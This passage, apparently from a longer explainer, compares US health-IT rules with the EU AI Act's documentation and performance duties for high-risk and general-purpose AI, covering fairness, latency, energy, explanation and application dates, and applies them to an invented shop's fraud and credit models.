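According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the nondiscrimination rule is left to cover them.

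That rule still requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find out whether a decision tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It is awkward to rely on because developers no longer have to give hospitals the source attributes, which contained the information they need to comply.

A hospital can still require this information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard contract. AMIA had warned that developers could turn features they once needed for certification into paid extras that smaller providers can't afford.

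### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest documentation duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The developer has to write technical documentation (contents listed in Annex IV) and instructions for the organisation that will use the system (contents listed in Article 13).

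| Subject | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Accuracy for the groups the system is meant for; measures of potentially discriminatory effects; dated and signed test reports | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Explanation | The system's general logic; technical measures that help users interpret its outputs | What the system can provide to explain its output, "where applicable" |
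| Computing resources | Resources used to develop, train and test the system; hardware it is meant to run on | Computing and hardware resources needed |
| Latency | No item | No item |
| Energy | No item | No item |

Only regulators and the independent bodies that assess products for them have a right to the technical documentation, which the developer must keep for ten years. Customers receive the instructions, so they may learn a system's overall accuracy without seeing the test reports behind it.

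The Act could still cover latency indirectly. It defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is broader than either the data scientists' or the software engineers' use of the word. Annex IV also requires the developer to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. A developer whose product has to respond within a tenth of a second could hardly defend metrics that left out latency.

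The documentation must also describe trade-offs the developer made in meeting the Act's requirements. The invented shop's decision record, which lists the rejected candidates and limits, would be a good start on that entry.

Articles 10 and 15 of the Act add performance duties to these disclosures, without setting numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them.

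Article 9 comes closest to the extended card. Developers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined before testing and that suit the system's purpose. The Act sets no figure for these thresholds, so a developer could choose a lenient one, such as a gap of five percentage points between two groups. A regulator who objected would have to argue that five points was inappropriate for that use.

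More specific values may come from technical standards, since a system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission gave the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards on documenting energy and other resource use, which may eventually fill the empty energy row in the table.

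### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 53 requires their developers to prepare one set of documents that regulators can request and a shorter set for companies that integrate the model into their own systems.

The documentation for regulators, described in Annex XI, includes the methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, the computing resources and time used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. It has no item for latency or for explaining individual outputs. Fairness results are not a separate item either, so a developer can describe how it checked its data for bias without reporting how the finished model's results differ between groups of people.

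Companies that build on the model get less information. Annex XII entitles them to details such as the model's architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its data, but it doesn't cover bias detection or energy. If the invented shop built a customer service assistant on such a model, it would have to ask the supplier about both or measure them itself. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

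The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that turns these annexes into fields. For training, the developer enters the energy used in megawatt-hours. For inference (use of the trained model), the developer enters the amount of computation needed for a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The form has no field for inference energy because that, like latency, depends on more than the model.

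### Dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Duty | Applies |
|---|---|
| Source attributes in certified US health software | From January 2025 until 28 December 2026 |
| EU documentation of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models released earlier |
| EU documentation of high-risk systems for listed purposes | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
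| EU documentation of high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, a European hospital or bank therefore can't yet use the high-risk rules to demand these documents from a supplier.

### Disclosing a value or meeting one

| Rule | What developers or users must disclose | What they must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Fairness, validity and maintenance, to users | Nothing |
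| HTI-1 risk management | A summary of their practices | Analysis and reduction of risks, without limits |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Nothing | Reasonable efforts by hospitals to find and reduce discrimination |
| AI Act, Annex IV and Article 13 | Test results and resources, to regulators and customers | Nothing beyond complete, current documents |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Accuracy, in the instructions | "Appropriate" accuracy, measures against bias, and testing against thresholds the developer sets |
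| AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Training resources and energy to regulators; less to other companies | Nothing beyond complete, current documents |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit for fairness, latency or explanation. This is understandable, because a limit that suits one product can be unreasonable for another, as IBM's FactSheet proposal noted for fairness. A legislator who set the permitted fairness gap at 0.5 percentage points would have to justify that number for payment checks, sepsis alerts and job applications.

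Leaving out the number shifts the work to somebody else. A disclosure duty has an effect only if people read the disclosures and act on them, so ONC's question about readers was fair, even if it went about answering it badly. A performance duty needs an inspector instead. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies had to meet a standard, and the agency in charge checked whether they did. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, partly because of late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Those decisions include review by people, so their timing is little guide to any model's latency.

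### The invented shop under the AI Act

The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the invented shop operated in the EU, its fraud model would probably not be high-risk, and its extended card would remain voluntary.

Suppose the shop lets customers pay in instalments and trains a second model to predict who will repay. That model would be high-risk, and the documentation duties would apply if the shop put it into service after 2 December 2027. Much of the fraud model's card could be used as a template. Its fairness entry already has error rates for each group, a limit set before the tests and a description of the data. Regulators would not look for the latency entry, but it would still be useful to the two teams.

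The explainability entry would need the most work. Customers whose payments the fraud model declines get only one general sentence of explanation, which would probably not be enough for a customer refused credit. That customer could usually invoke Article 86, which gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them and of the decision's main elements.
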